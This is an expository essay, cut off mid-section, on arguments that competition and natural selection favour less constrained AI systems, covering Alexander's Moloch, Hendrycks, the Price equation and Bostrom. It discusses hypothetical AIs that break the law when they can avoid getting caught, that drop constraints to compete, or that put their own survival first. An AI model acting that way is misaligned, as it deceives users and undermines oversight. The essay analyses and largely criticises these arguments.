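# Moloch and natural selection: arguments that competition must favour less constrained AI systems

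## What does it mean to call competition a law of nature?

Some of the best-known arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) risk concern competition rather than any single system or developer. Firms compete for customers, states compete for military and economic power, and AI systems compete, in a looser sense, to be used. Most competitors accept some constraints, meaning rules or values that stop them from doing things that would help them compete. For example, a firm may delay a release to finish its safety tests, and an AI system may refuse to deceive a customer. Proponents of these arguments worry that competition favours whichever competitors accept the fewest constraints, whatever anyone intends. Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) popularised this idea, and Dan Hendrycks's *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) gave it an explicitly Darwinian form.

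The general argument has four steps. First, competitors differ in how constrained they are. Second, constraints are a disadvantage, because a competitor that rules out an action loses whatever it would have gained from it. Third, less constrained competitors therefore gain more customers, territory or copies. Finally, the more constrained either disappear or drop their constraints to keep up, which leaves the population less constrained than before.

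The argument depends largely on the claim that constraints put an agent at a disadvantage. Hendrycks defends this claim by comparing an AI agent told never to break the law with one told only to avoid getting caught. The less constrained agent has every option the stricter one has, and more. It may seldom break the law, but it will do better when breaking the law helps. This reasoning is sound when the environment does not react to the agent, but it can fail when other parties respond to what they know about the agent. A bank that knows an agent is willing to steal may refuse it access to accounts and give the business to the stricter agent.

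Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, set out the idea in *Darwin Among the Machines* (1863), a letter to *The Press* of Christchurch, New Zealand, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Butler proposed that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals and plants. Although the selecting force in his account was therefore human preference, he called the eventual supremacy of machines "simply a question of time".

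### Incentive, selection and imitation

The last step of the argument, in which constrained competitors disappear or conform, covers three different processes.

One mechanism is incentive. A firm's managers skip a safety test because they see that doing so would gain them market share, or because they fear that a rival is about to skip it. No firm has to go bankrupt for this to happen. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing course alone. Competitors are in a multipolar trap when each gains by giving something up, but all end up worse off once all have done so. Alexander calls the pressure that such traps exert Moloch, after a figure in Allen Ginsberg's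 poem "Howl".

Under selection, the average firm becomes less constrained even if no individual firm loosens its constraints, because constrained firms lose ground and close while their less constrained rivals grow. Under imitation, by contrast, a losing firm survives by copying a winner, so the winner's traits spread without the loser closing.

Writers often fail to distinguish these processes. The entry *Moloch* on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines Moloch as a bad Nash equilibrium, which results from incentives. It then illustrates the definition with a passage from Alexander in which those who refuse to sacrifice a value "die out", which is selection. Its own example combines incentives and selection. Scientists spend ever more time on grant applications because they have reason to keep up with their peers, and anyone who stops soon loses their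 place to someone who continues.

A forum post, *Why Moloch is actually the God of Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemmas*, separates them more carefully. A single prisoner's dilemma contains no dying out and no process that continues until things cannot get worse, so the post substitutes an evolutionary version. In a large population, each individual either always cooperates or always defects. Individuals meet in random pairs and reproduce in proportion to their payoffs. If x is the share of cooperators, and f_C and f_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors, then x changes at the rate

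x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D).

Suppose that two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 5 while the cooperator earns 0. If x is the share of cooperators, cooperators average 3x and defectors average 1 + 4x. The difference is −(1 + x), which is always negative, so cooperators dwindle towards zero from any mixed starting point. This result is a theorem about one model, though the post likens the decline to the effect of a physical force and places it in the territory of "laws of nature". In the comments, the post's author agrees that cooperation can survive in evolutionary models where players remember past games or interact mainly with neighbours.

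Incentives, selection and imitation depend on different conditions. An incentive can work in a single round, and a credible agreement or a fine can remove it just as fast. Selection needs repeated rounds in which some competitors shrink or exit, and it stalls where weak firms survive on subsidies or loyal customers. Imitation works only if competitors can see who succeeds and copy what made them successful.

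Imitation can also leave constraints in place. Hendrycks expects corporations with less capable designs to copy more capable ones, and he gives the example of web browsers. After Google's Chrome won most users, Microsoft built its Edge browser on the same underlying technology. But a firm can copy a rival's browser engine without copying its privacy policy. For the same reason, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that natural selection weakens when improvements pass freely between lineages. A competitor can copy the feature that made the winner succeed and keep the rest of its own design.

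### Lewontin's conditions and the Price equation

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin stated the minimum requirements for natural selection in 1970, and most writers on AI and evolution start from them. As Boudry and Friederich set them out, they are:

1. Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, functioning or behaviour.
2. Differential fitness: the different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
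3. Heredity: parents and offspring resemble one another in how much they contribute to future generations.

None of the listed conditions involves genes, and Lewontin dropped the remaining biological vocabulary in his later version. Hendrycks loosens the heredity condition further, to "retention", which requires only some similarity between successive versions. An AI system can meet this condition when developers modify an earlier model, when one system imitates another, or when a new model trained from scratch reuses an old dataset.

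On that reading, AI development plainly meets the conditions, but so does almost any product that comes in versions. The conditions also don't determine the direction of change. For selection to erode constraints, AI systems must differ in how constrained they are, their successors must inherit their level of constraint, and less constrained systems must spread faster. A market in which buyers pay extra for law-abiding agents would also satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but constraint would increase in it. Boudry and Friederich add that populations can be more or less Darwinian. They compare populations on dimensions taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, such as how faithful copying is and how far success depends on an individual's own features. Most computer viruses, for instance, are a marginal case because they copy themselves without varying. Boudry and Friederich object that Hendrycks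 shows that AI systems meet the minimum conditions, but not how far they exceed them.

*The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) makes the condition of heredity more concrete by treating AI models that developers retrain on the output of earlier models, or merge from several, as generations in a population. A simple learner retrained on its parent's output exactly reproduces the Wright–Fisher process, the textbook model of genetic drift, in which traits become more or less common by chance. A trait can therefore spread among AI models without giving them any advantage, so a decline in constraint over several generations would not by itself be evidence of selection. Gilestro also finds that training a child model on the average of its parents' outputs cancels the benefit of having several parents, while a merger that keeps each parent's strongest contribution preserves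 it.

The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, measures how much of a change is due to selection. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives it from definitions alone. Sort a population into types, and label each type with a number i. Then:

- q_i is the share of the population that belongs to type i;
- w_i is the fitness of type i, here the rate at which people or systems copy it;
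- w̄ is the average fitness of the population, the sum of q_i × w_i over all types;
- z_i is the amount of the trait of interest that type i has, and z̄ is its population average;
- Δz_i is the difference between the average trait of type i's descendants and z_i itself;
- Δz̄ is the change in the population average from one round to the next.

With these definitions,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

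Cov(w, z) is the covariance of fitness and trait, which is the average of w × z minus the product of their averages. It is positive when types with more of the trait have more descendants, and it represents selection. E(w Δz) is the average of the changes Δz_i, with each type weighted by its share and its fitness. It represents everything else that makes descendants differ from their ancestors, including copying errors and deliberate redesign.

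In an invented example, half of a population of AI systems is unconstrained, and users copy these systems at 1.1 times the rate of the rest. Let z be 1 for an unconstrained system and 0 for a constrained one, so that z̄ is the unconstrained share. Average fitness is 0.5 × 1.1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.05, and the covariance between fitness and z is 0.55 − 1.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. If every copy has the same z as its original, E(w Δz) is zero, and the share rises by 0.025 / 1.05, or about 0.024, to 52.4% after one round. The ratio of unconstrained to constrained systems grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. After ten rounds it is about 2.59 to 1, an unconstrained share of about 72%.

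The figure for ten rounds, unlike the figure for one, assumes that the advantage stays at 1.1 throughout. Frank points out that the Price equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through many rounds of selection. The calculation also needs the fitnesses for each new round, and in a market or an arms race those may change as the population does.

The example also assumes that nobody interferes with the copies. If developers instead catch and constrain one in twenty of the new unconstrained copies, E(w Δz) is 0.5 × 1.1 × (−0.05) = −0.0275. This is slightly larger in size than the selection term, so the unconstrained share falls.

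| Rounds | Unconstrained share, no correction | Unconstrained share, one copy in twenty corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 48.1% |
| 50 | 99.2% | 45.5% |

With this rate of correction, the share settles at 45%. If developers correct at least one copy in eleven, unconstrained systems die out despite their advantage. Whether anyone could detect and correct that many copies depends on institutions and engineering, which the equation does not model.

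Researchers have begun to measure such quantities inside AI training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the Price equation for reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward a language model for good answers. Their population consists of pairs of prompts and answers, and the fitness of a pair is the factor by which a training step changes its probability. In one experiment, they trained a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint suggesting an answer, and they varied how often the hint was right. Models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in later tests, though no reward depended on agreeing with the hint. Estimates from the Price equation closely matched the measured change.

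That is good evidence that training can spread a trait nobody chose if the trait tends to accompany what the trainers reward. But the direction of the effect depended on the set-up. In a simpler simulation with the same reward throughout, Soubki and colleagues made a trait more or less common by changing only whether it accompanied good or bad answers. They also studied a population within a single model, so the results do not bear directly on rivalry between firms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers another formal account of which training pressures make traits more common, and describes the subject as still dominated by qualitative arguments.

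### Four strengths of claim

People who say that competition favours the unconstrained may mean that this is a mathematical identity, that it will happen if certain conditions hold, that it tends to happen in observed cases, or that it is inevitable. The dispute is largely about which of these claims anyone has shown to be true.

The Price equation is an identity that holds for any population whose members can be matched with descendants, so no fact about AI could refute it. Frank quotes critics who object to this, including Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield, who call the equation the equivalent of a tautology, and Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues, who compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice always to score one goal more than the opponent. Frank replies that a formal equivalence can still be useful, because it separates selection from other causes of change. Both sides can be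 right. Hendrycks correctly notes that the equation contains no reference to biology, which allows Darwinian reasoning to extend to software. But the equation holds just as well for a population that is becoming more constrained. And because observers can work out fitness afterwards, from which types left more descendants, "the fitter variants spread" may only restate what happened.

A conditional prediction adds factual assumptions to the equation. If AI systems vary in constraint, copies inherit it, the less constrained spread faster and nobody corrects the result, then constraint will decline. Anyone who rejects such a prediction has to say which of its conditions fails. Hendrycks mostly makes claims of this kind. He writes that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development" and that it "tends to" produce selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that spreads a variant at others'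 expense, with or without intent. He also allows that unprecedented global coordination could thwart the process. OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Boudry and Friederich quote, likewise predicted that if AI systems "are not programmed correctly", natural selection would favour those that put their own survival first.

Establishing an observed tendency requires a record of cases in which less constrained competitors usually won. A few exceptions would not refute it, though they might show where it stops. The cases must also concern constraint, and examples of evolution in technology often do not. Hendrycks says Internet Explorer lost its users because it was slow, unstable, increasingly incompatible with websites and vulnerable to security threats. This is a case of selection among products, and the less secure product lost.

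Inevitability is a much stronger claim, and a tendency does not establish it, no matter how regular. In the passage that the AI Alignment Forum quotes, Alexander describes a process that continues until competitors have traded away every value they can, and Butler thought that no "truly philosophic mind" could doubt the outcome. For the outcome to be inevitable, unconstrained systems would have to keep their advantage in every environment people could create, and no government, firm or group of buyers could have the power to change what gets copied or to correct the copies. In the example above, the 10% advantage would have to last about fifty rounds before unconstrained systems made up 99% of the population, and developers would have to correct almost none of them during that time.

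## What does "Meditations on Moloch" argue?

Scott Alexander posted *Meditations on Moloch* on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 30 July 2014. He builds the essay around the second part of Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", which blames Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice, for the misery of modern cities. Alexander reads the poem as an answer to a question from C. S. Lewis: if the earth could be fair and everyone glad and wise, what gives us prisons, smokestacks and asylums instead? He then quotes a dialogue from the *Principia Discordia*, the scripture of a parody religion. A man complains to a goddess that people everywhere hurt one another, and she asks what is wrong with that if it is what they want. He answers that everybody hates it, and she replies that in that case they should stop.

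"Meditations on Moloch" is about why people don't stop taking part in systems they hate. Alexander pictures such a system as a demon, Moloch, because imagining it as an agent brings out "the degree to which the system isn't an agent". He does not believe that a demon runs the world. His first example involves no competition. In an imaginary society, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and kill anyone who disobeys, objects or fails to enforce the rules. Every citizen hates the arrangement, but each obeys because they expect the others to enforce it.

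Alexander compares incentives to gravity. Because water obeys gravity, an observer can look at dry terrain and work out where a river will run. He thinks we can predict a civilisation's institutions in the same way, by assuming that people obey incentives. People can change their incentives, as they can dig canals, but he adds that they will do so only when they have an incentive to.

### The fish farms

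The essay's most detailed example is a lake with a thousand identical fish farms, each owned by a different company. Alexander supposes that a farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water, and that each farm's waste lowers every farm's profit by $1 a month. If all thousand farms pollute, none earns anything. A filter that removes a farm's waste costs $300 a month to run. If k farms have no working filter, a farm with a filter earns 700 − k dollars a month and a farm without one earns 1,000 − k.

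| Farms without a filter | Monthly profit with a filter | Monthly profit without a filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

At first every farm runs a filter and earns $700. Then a farmer called Steve disconnects his, which saves him $300 but costs him $1 through his own pollution, so he gains $299. Every other farmer would gain the same amount by disconnecting, however many have already done so. Each disconnection also costs the other farms a total of $999. The others notice how much Steve earns and copy him. Once more than 300 farms have disconnected, even the polluters earn less than they did when everyone filtered.

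Steve then proposes a voluntary pact. Everyone signs except a farmer called Mike, who earns $999 while the rest earn $699, and the signatories gradually drop out to match him. Alexander concludes that a self-interested farmer has some reason to sign such a pact but often a stronger reason to stay out while everyone else signs.

In this story, incentive and imitation alone lead farms to stop filtering. No farm closes, and a farm that kept filtering would not lose money until more than 700 others had stopped. Only then could selection begin to remove the farms that still filter.

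The same figures make agreement more feasible than the story suggests. If exactly m farms filter, each of them earns m − 300 dollars a month, so any group larger than 300 does better than if nobody filtered. Suppose 301 farms agree to filter only as long as all 301 do. Each member earns $1 a month, and anyone who leaves ends the pact and earns nothing. Members therefore have a small reason to stay, even though farms outside the pact earn $300 more.

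### Traps of incentive and traps of selection

The essay gives fourteen examples, which Zvi Mowshowitz lists in order in *Moloch Hasn't Won*. The table sorts them by the process that mainly causes the bad result.

| Example | What happens | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both players keep defecting | Incentive |
| Dollar auction | The runner-up must also pay, so bids pass the value of the prize | Incentive |
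| Fish farms | Farmers disconnect their filters | Incentive and imitation |
| Rats on a crowded island | Rats that only compete and eat displace rats that make art | Selection |
| Sweatshops | Employers keep wages low for fear of cheaper rivals | Incentive and selection |
| Two-income families | Parents take second jobs to bid for the same houses | Incentive |
| Early farming | Farmers displace foragers, though farming may have made life worse | Selection |
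| Arms races | Each state arms because others do | Incentive |
| Cancer | Cells that multiply fastest spread and kill the body | Selection |
| Local governments | Towns offer subsidies and lax rules to attract firms | Incentive |
| Education | Students compete for prestigious degrees | Incentive |
| Science | Researchers and journals keep using unreliable methods | Incentive |
| Corporate welfare | Governments hand subsidies to firms | Incentive |
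| The US Congress | Legislators fail to fix problems they recognise | Incentive |

Alexander says that one principle unites these multipolar traps. In each, competitors have a chance to get ahead by sacrificing something else they value. He writes, "Those who take it prosper. Those who don't take it die out." He treats the last four examples as a weaker kind of trap, in which competition prevents improvement but is not intense enough to reduce anyone to subsistence.

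The principle describes selection, but most of the examples are incentive traps. Bidders in a dollar auction don't die out, and neither do families who decline a second job and end up in a worse school district. Only the examples of rats, prehistoric farmers and cells rest mainly on selection. Among modern institutions, the sweatshop comes closest. Its owner may wish to pay the workers more, and so may many rivals, but without an "ironclad guarantee" that nobody will undercut the rest, an owner who raises wages goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is a form of selection, and the threat of it gives owners an incentive to keep wages low.

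Alexander then compares capitalism with evolution. Fit companies survive, expand and inspire others, and unfit ones die out along with their "company DNA". But he defines a fit company as one that customers want to buy from, so a firm whose customers care about working conditions could become fitter by treating its workers well.

In *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a December 2015 reply on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón doubts that Alexander's examples share a principle. Ricón asks which other value the players sacrifice in a prisoner's dilemma or a dollar auction, and points out that a cancer cell does not respond to incentives. Ricón reads Alexander as using the name Moloch for ignorance, irrationality, perverse incentives and the imperfections of human biology. In Ricón's view, bidders in a dollar auction mostly suffer from ignorance, and one person can stop the game by explaining the rules.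 Ricón attributes Las Vegas, which Alexander doubts any philosophy could endorse, more to human biology.

The objection matters because these problems have different remedies. Explaining the situation to the bidders may rescue them, but the fish farmers already understand theirs. Ricón also suggests that the sweatshop owners may not care much about their workers, in which case they pay low wages by choice rather than because competition forces them to. Low wages alone don't show which explanation is right.

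### The four restraints and how technology weakens them

If the principle operated without limit, very little that people value would be left by now. Alexander gives four reasons why so much survives and argues that technological progress threatens each of them.

The first restraint is excess resources. When there is plenty to go round, people can spend time on art, philosophy and love without losing to those who don't. Alexander calls the present period of abundance "the dream time", a term from the economist Robin Hanson. He expects it to end if population catches up with resources, which could happen very quickly among digital minds that can copy themselves until they fill all available hardware. Ricón replies that fertility in richer countries has fallen below replacement, and that laws could bind digital people as they bind people now. Ricón also points out that industrial innovation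 freed much of humanity from the Malthusian trap, in which population grows until most people live at subsistence. Technology has therefore strengthened this restraint in the past. Alexander needs a reason to think future technology will differ, and the reason he gives is how easily digital minds can be copied.

Physical limits are the second restraint. In Alexander's example, a slave owner who cares only about output still has to feed slaves and let them rest, because exhausted people produce little. Technology could relax these limits, and he imagines an owner who uses meal replacements, stimulants and satellite tracking to extract more work. He regards the harsh slavery of the American South as an economically inefficient exception. Ricón disputes that it was inefficient, citing work by the economic historian Robert Fogel and a later summary of the literature. If Ricón is right, physical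 limits protected people less than Alexander supposed, even before modern technology. But slavery ended anyway, and Ricón observes that people can abolish a profitable practice because they believe it is wrong.

The third restraint is that many competitions reward those who give people what they want. "You win at capitalism partly by satisfying customers' values", Alexander writes, and politicians win elections partly by satisfying voters. He illustrates how fragile this is with coffee plantations in Ethiopia. If the growers discover a pesticide that raises yields but makes customers sick, and neither customers nor regulators know about it, the growers can sell to Americans without serving their interests. Alexander expects them to use the pesticide. If someone later invents a robot that picks coffee, the growers no longer need to satisfy workers either. People who neither buy the coffee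 nor pick it, such as conservationists worried about a rare bird, never had any leverage over the growers.

Voters' wishes may also protect them less. Alexander compares the think tanks that develop propaganda to laboratories that release new germs into a city where everyone uses the same trains. If political persuasion keeps improving, a party might win by changing what voters believe without serving them any better. Ricón is more optimistic about truth in the long run, and expects laboratories, governments or consumers to discover the pesticide and sue the growers. Property rights and laws can also protect the bird. This answer is reasonable for countries with working courts, but it relies on people agreeing to make and enforce rules, which is Alexander's fourth restraint.

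Alexander's examples of coordination include governments, social codes, guilds, friendships and religions, all of which change individuals' incentives. But the people who run these institutions also compete with one another for jobs, votes and status, so the institutions can fall into traps of their own. Alexander allows that technology may make coordination easier, but he fears that it will also put some activities beyond the reach of coordination, such as untraceable and unstoppable sales of dangerous products. By his definition, a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) would hold more power than everyone else combined, and no coalition could make it cooperate.

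Alexander sums up the effect of unlimited technology on multipolar traps as "very bad". He supports this with plausible stories about how each restraint might fail. He does not estimate how fast technology weakens the restraints or compare that with how fast it strengthens them, and the result depends on which is faster.

### Why Alexander hopes for a superintelligence

If coordination is the only lasting restraint, the coordinator must be free of competition. Alexander finds a partial answer among the neoreactionaries, a group of online writers who reject democracy in favour of strong central authority. He calls an absolute monarch an "unincentivized incentivizer", someone who has no rivals left inside the country and can set the rules for everyone else. Alexander thinks this is the strongest argument for neoreaction, but he sees two problems. The monarch may turn out to be a Stalin or a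 Caligula, and even a wise monarch rules only one country. A society that bans bioweapons research and runs its economy to serve human interests still has neighbours that do neither, and their armies, diseases or products may destroy it.

The philosopher Nick Land drew the opposite lesson. He advises people to conform to Gnon, a name for the laws of nature, because societies that defy them suffer. Alexander answers that conforming may help a society outlast its rivals for a while, but that the same laws will eventually destroy it too. He also denies that success in competition makes something good. Even if patriarchy made societies stronger, he argues, women's welfare would play no more part in its spread than the welfare of caterpillars plays in the evolution of wasps that lay eggs in them. He also accuses Land of overlooking the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level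 of intelligence could pursue almost any goal. If the thesis is true, the winners of a long competition could be highly intelligent and care about nothing that people value.

Since neither obedience nor a local refuge would work, Alexander wants to end the competition everywhere. He proposes to "install a Gardener over the entire universe who optimizes for human values". Nick Bostrom would call this a singleton, a world with a single highest decision-making authority that can prevent threats to its own supremacy. Alexander takes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* the idea that machines smarter than people could design still smarter ones, and soon become too powerful for any competitor to challenge. If their makers gave such a machine the right values, it could permanently restrain competition everywhere, which governments do only locally and for a time. He names this hope Elua, after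 a god of "flowers and free love" in a series of fantasy novels.

In the essay, Alexander answers a critic called Hurlock, who had accused him of being a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to go beyond human limits) and of wanting to rule the universe. Alexander admits both, but says he would like humans, or something that respects them, to rule it. He responds to the charge of hubris by arguing that his critics' alternatives require more of it, because they expect a blind process to spare those who submit to it, or expect a wall to keep it out for ever. His own plan, he says, is at least "an actionable strategy".

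The reply is a stronger argument against submission than for the plan. Ricón agrees that a single benevolent power follows from Alexander's premises, but notes that the plan requires building a superintelligence and making it benevolent, both of which are hard. The plan would also be subject to the competition it is supposed to end, because the people building the Gardener would probably be competing with others to build one first. If competition forces developers to give up whatever slows them down, it could force them to give up the care needed to get the machine's values right.

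Alexander is best read as arguing that competition will eventually destroy nearly everything people value unless a single power ends it. Some of his sentences, read alone, make the bad outcome sound inevitable. He writes that business practices "are set by Moloch", that nobody else has any choice in the matter, and that the chance to gain power by sacrificing what one loves will be irresistible for as long as it exists. But he limits the claim about companies to "sufficiently intense competition", and he predicts disaster only "absent an extraordinary effort to divert" the river. His conditional claim is still much stronger than saying that competition tends to erode constraints, because it rules out a future in which many separate powers go on restraining one another through laws, norms and agreements.

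### Are people selfish enough, and is competition perfect enough?

Ricón defends that kind of future. He thinks Alexander reaches his conclusion by treating people as wholly selfish, and that assuming they are 95% selfish would be enough to avoid it. In *Granite Cocks vs Robot Overlords* (2021), an episode of the podcast Very Bad Wizards, the hosts, a philosopher and a psychologist, similarly ask whether Alexander's view of human nature ignores the work of Joe Henrich, who studies how culture sustains cooperation, and of the economist Robert Frank.

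The fish farms allow a rough test of Ricón's figure. Suppose each farmer values a dollar earned by another farm at 5 cents. Disconnecting a filter earns the farmer $299 and costs the other farms $999, which the farmer counts as a loss of about $50. The farmer still disconnects, and would keep the filter only if they valued other farms' dollars at about 30 cents or more. Alternatively, suppose 5% of the farmers are completely unselfish and always filter. These 50 farms share the lake with 950 polluters, and each loses $250 a month until it closes. On either reading, a small amount of altruism is not enough to clean the lake.

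Ricón's own solution for the farms is a contract in which every farmer agrees to run a filter on condition that all the others sign too, and a court fines anyone who later cheats. Refusing to sign now means zero profit and signing means $700 a month, while any fine above $299 a month removes the gain from cheating. One stubborn farmer might demand a payment from each of the others before signing, but Ricón points out that this would only redistribute the total profit of $700,000 a month. That is true of a single holdout, but a contract that needs a thousand signatures gives every farmer the same veto, and the bargaining could fail. A contract that takes effect with fewer signatures would reduce this risk.

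Alexander would count both the contract and the court as coordination, so he and Ricón disagree mainly about how readily people create such arrangements. Ricón thinks they do so often. People play most of their prisoner's dilemmas repeatedly with the same partners, and Ricón cites an experiment by Khadjavi and Lange as evidence that even actual prisoners often cooperate. Competing firms sometimes cooperate too. PayPal and Elon Musk's X.com merged on equal terms in 2000 instead of continuing to compete, and makers of cathode-ray tubes formed a cartel to shrink their declining industry in an orderly way. Ricón plays down the fact that a cartel can relieve the pressure on its members at the expense of their customers. Ricón also cites research that found no race to the bottom in emissions or environmental certification, but accepts some evidence of one in employment protection.

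Ricón replies to the river analogy that if incentives alone determined institutions, people everywhere would respond to the same incentives in the same way. Ricón thinks that giving Liberia Finland's incentive structure would not turn it into a Nordic country, because people's beliefs about what is fair also shape what they do. These beliefs help to explain why people set up courts and obey them. A modest concern for others may matter more in setting up such institutions than it did in the lake example, because organising a contract is a small, one-off expense for a farmer, whereas a farmer who filters alone pays every month.

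Mowshowitz's 2019 reply is about competition itself. A market is perfectly competitive when it has many buyers and sellers, identical products, free entry and exit, complete information and no costs of moving goods, among other conditions. The price then falls to the cost of producing one more unit. In *Perfect Competition*, the next post in the series, Mowshowitz accepts as mathematically true that such competition destroys everything except what the competitors compete over, but argues that competition must be imperfect because much of value remains.

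The inference is sound, but its premise goes further than standard economics. Perfect competition leaves a firm with no spare profit to spend on anything its customers won't pay for. The customers still gain from low prices and can spend what they save on whatever they value. Even in this extreme case, competition threatens only the freedom of producers to act on values that buyers do not share.

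Mowshowitz reviews Alexander's examples and finds that most of the predicted disasters have not happened. Coffee does not regularly contain poison, most employers pay more than the minimum wage, and local governments often pass rules that businesses dislike. Foragers never completely died out. Military budgets mostly stay at a reasonable share of the economy, and the United States has long complained that its allies spend too little. Mowshowitz thinks readers wrongly assume that anyone who can become more competitive by sacrificing something must do so. Mowshowitz suggests instead that people often sacrifice what they value so that others will see them do it, and that this seldom makes them more efficient, but admits to having given no evidence for this.

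In most of the examples on this list, the trap is weaker than Alexander's principle implies. The examples are strong evidence against the view that competition has already made the present hopeless, but weaker evidence against Alexander, who says that the present is unusually safe and explains why. Mowshowitz also concedes that human success so far would be no protection against "an AGI or other super strong optimization process" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that matches people across most tasks). Ricón likewise does not rule out the two futures that Alexander fears most, a world of copied digital minds and a hostile superintelligence.

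The two critics' objections are stronger against the reasoning that leads Alexander to those futures. He begins with fishermen and sweatshops and ends with superintelligence, and the familiar cases make the last one seem like another example of the same problem. Ricón separates problems that somebody knows how to solve, which include most of the everyday traps, from those that nobody does yet. If people usually escape the everyday traps, we cannot conclude from them that competition among advanced AI systems would end in disaster. That prediction has to be based on what would be different about these systems, such as how easily they could be copied and whether anyone could still enforce an agreement against them.

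## Would long competition remove what people value?

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), published ten years before Alexander's essay, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what competition would do to minds that can copy themselves. He argued against what he called the Panglossian view, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. On this view, we can trust evolution to keep leading somewhere good because its biological, cultural and technological forms have produced consciousness, language, science and prosperity.

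Bostrom's first objection is that the record may owe a lot to luck. Even if life had died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, anyone able to think about the question would live on one of the remaining planets and look back on the same long history of progress. That history is therefore weak evidence of how likely progress was. His second objection is that even a reliable trend can end when the conditions behind it change. He develops this point in two scenarios, which he presents as possibilities rather than forecasts.

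### Minds without leisure or consciousness

The first scenario begins with uploading, which means scanning a human brain in enough detail to run it as a computer program. Some uploads make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to separate mental abilities into modules, and uploads start to hire specialist modules for arithmetic, for language and eventually for decisions about their own lives. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so they lose ground to those who outsource. The resulting economy may be rich and technologically advanced, but if nothing in it is conscious, nobody benefits from it. Bostrom allows that the most efficient arrangement could resemble a human mind, because modules may work well only alongside others tailored to them, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

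In the second scenario, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. A taste for humour, games, art and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but it may not help anyone in a future economy. The fittest worker might spend its life improving "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

Bostrom argues that the past two centuries of rising incomes, which seem to be evidence against this, reflect an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that our desires no longer match what would give us the most descendants. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, and human reproduction is slow, so the economy has outgrown the population. Uploads could double their numbers in days. A population that doubled every week would be about 4,500 trillion times larger after a year. No economy could keep up, since even a civilisation expanding in all directions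 at the speed of light would acquire resources at a rate that rises only with the square of time. Without limits on copying, incomes would fall until uploads could no longer afford to copy themselves often.

Bostrom doubts that play would survive as a costly signal, like a peacock's tail, which advertises its owner's health. Many such displays serve to attract mates, and uploads need not reproduce sexually. An auditor who could inspect a mind directly would also give more reliable information using fewer resources. And some costly displays have little value in themselves, such as the potlatch ceremonies at which Kwakiutl chiefs competed by destroying their own wealth.

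### Why Bostrom turns to a singleton

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they keep consciousness and the pursuits that make life worthwhile. Such agents could lose a competition by dying out, or by holding a shrinking share of the world's wealth while their numbers stay the same. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because their rivals use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. But the two outcomes are very different for anyone who cares mainly about whether such lives continue at all.

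One response would be to prevent non-eudaemonic agents from arising. Error-correcting codes could prevent random copying mistakes, but learning and new combinations of modules might still change what an agent wants. Some people alive today would also happily copy themselves and give up leisure to get ahead. Bostrom therefore prefers to change which agents succeed, for example by taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic agents. He gives three reasons why private spending on what people value would not be enough. Powerful rivals might steal from eudaemonic agents or lobby for laws against them. The agents' values might drift over the generations. And everyone might want eudaemonic lives to exist in the distant future but leave others to pay for them.

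A single country could adopt these taxes, but it would grow more slowly than rivals that cared only about output. In Bostrom's words, selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level". The country would dwindle or repeal the taxes, and it might repeal them early if it saw this coming. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no external competitors.

His definition of a singleton is broad enough to cover a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine like Alexander's Gardener, a democratic world government, a stable alliance of leading powers and even a shared moral code that enforces itself. This makes his conclusion easier to defend, since almost any lasting worldwide agreement would count as a singleton. The conclusion still rules out a future in which separate powers protect what they value without agreeing on anything.

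The argument that long competition would remove what people value depends on two premises: protecting what people value must slow a country's growth, and a country that grows more slowly must eventually lose what it already has. The second premise does not always hold, even in a model of extreme competition.

### The race into space

The model comes from Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), which analyses a wave of interstellar colonisation. Colonists send out "seeds", which can range from pollen-sized probes to large ships. A seed lands at an "oasis" such as a star, builds up local industry and launches more seeds. Hanson assumes that colonists have varied values, that colonies act independently and that nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed oases.

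Let x be the distance between one generation of colonies and the next, and T the time between them. If each colony launches N seeds, and A seeds must set out for one to survive the journey, then G = N / A is the average number that arrive. Colonists at the leading edge end up with the strategy that solves this problem:

maximise x / T, subject to G ≥ 1.

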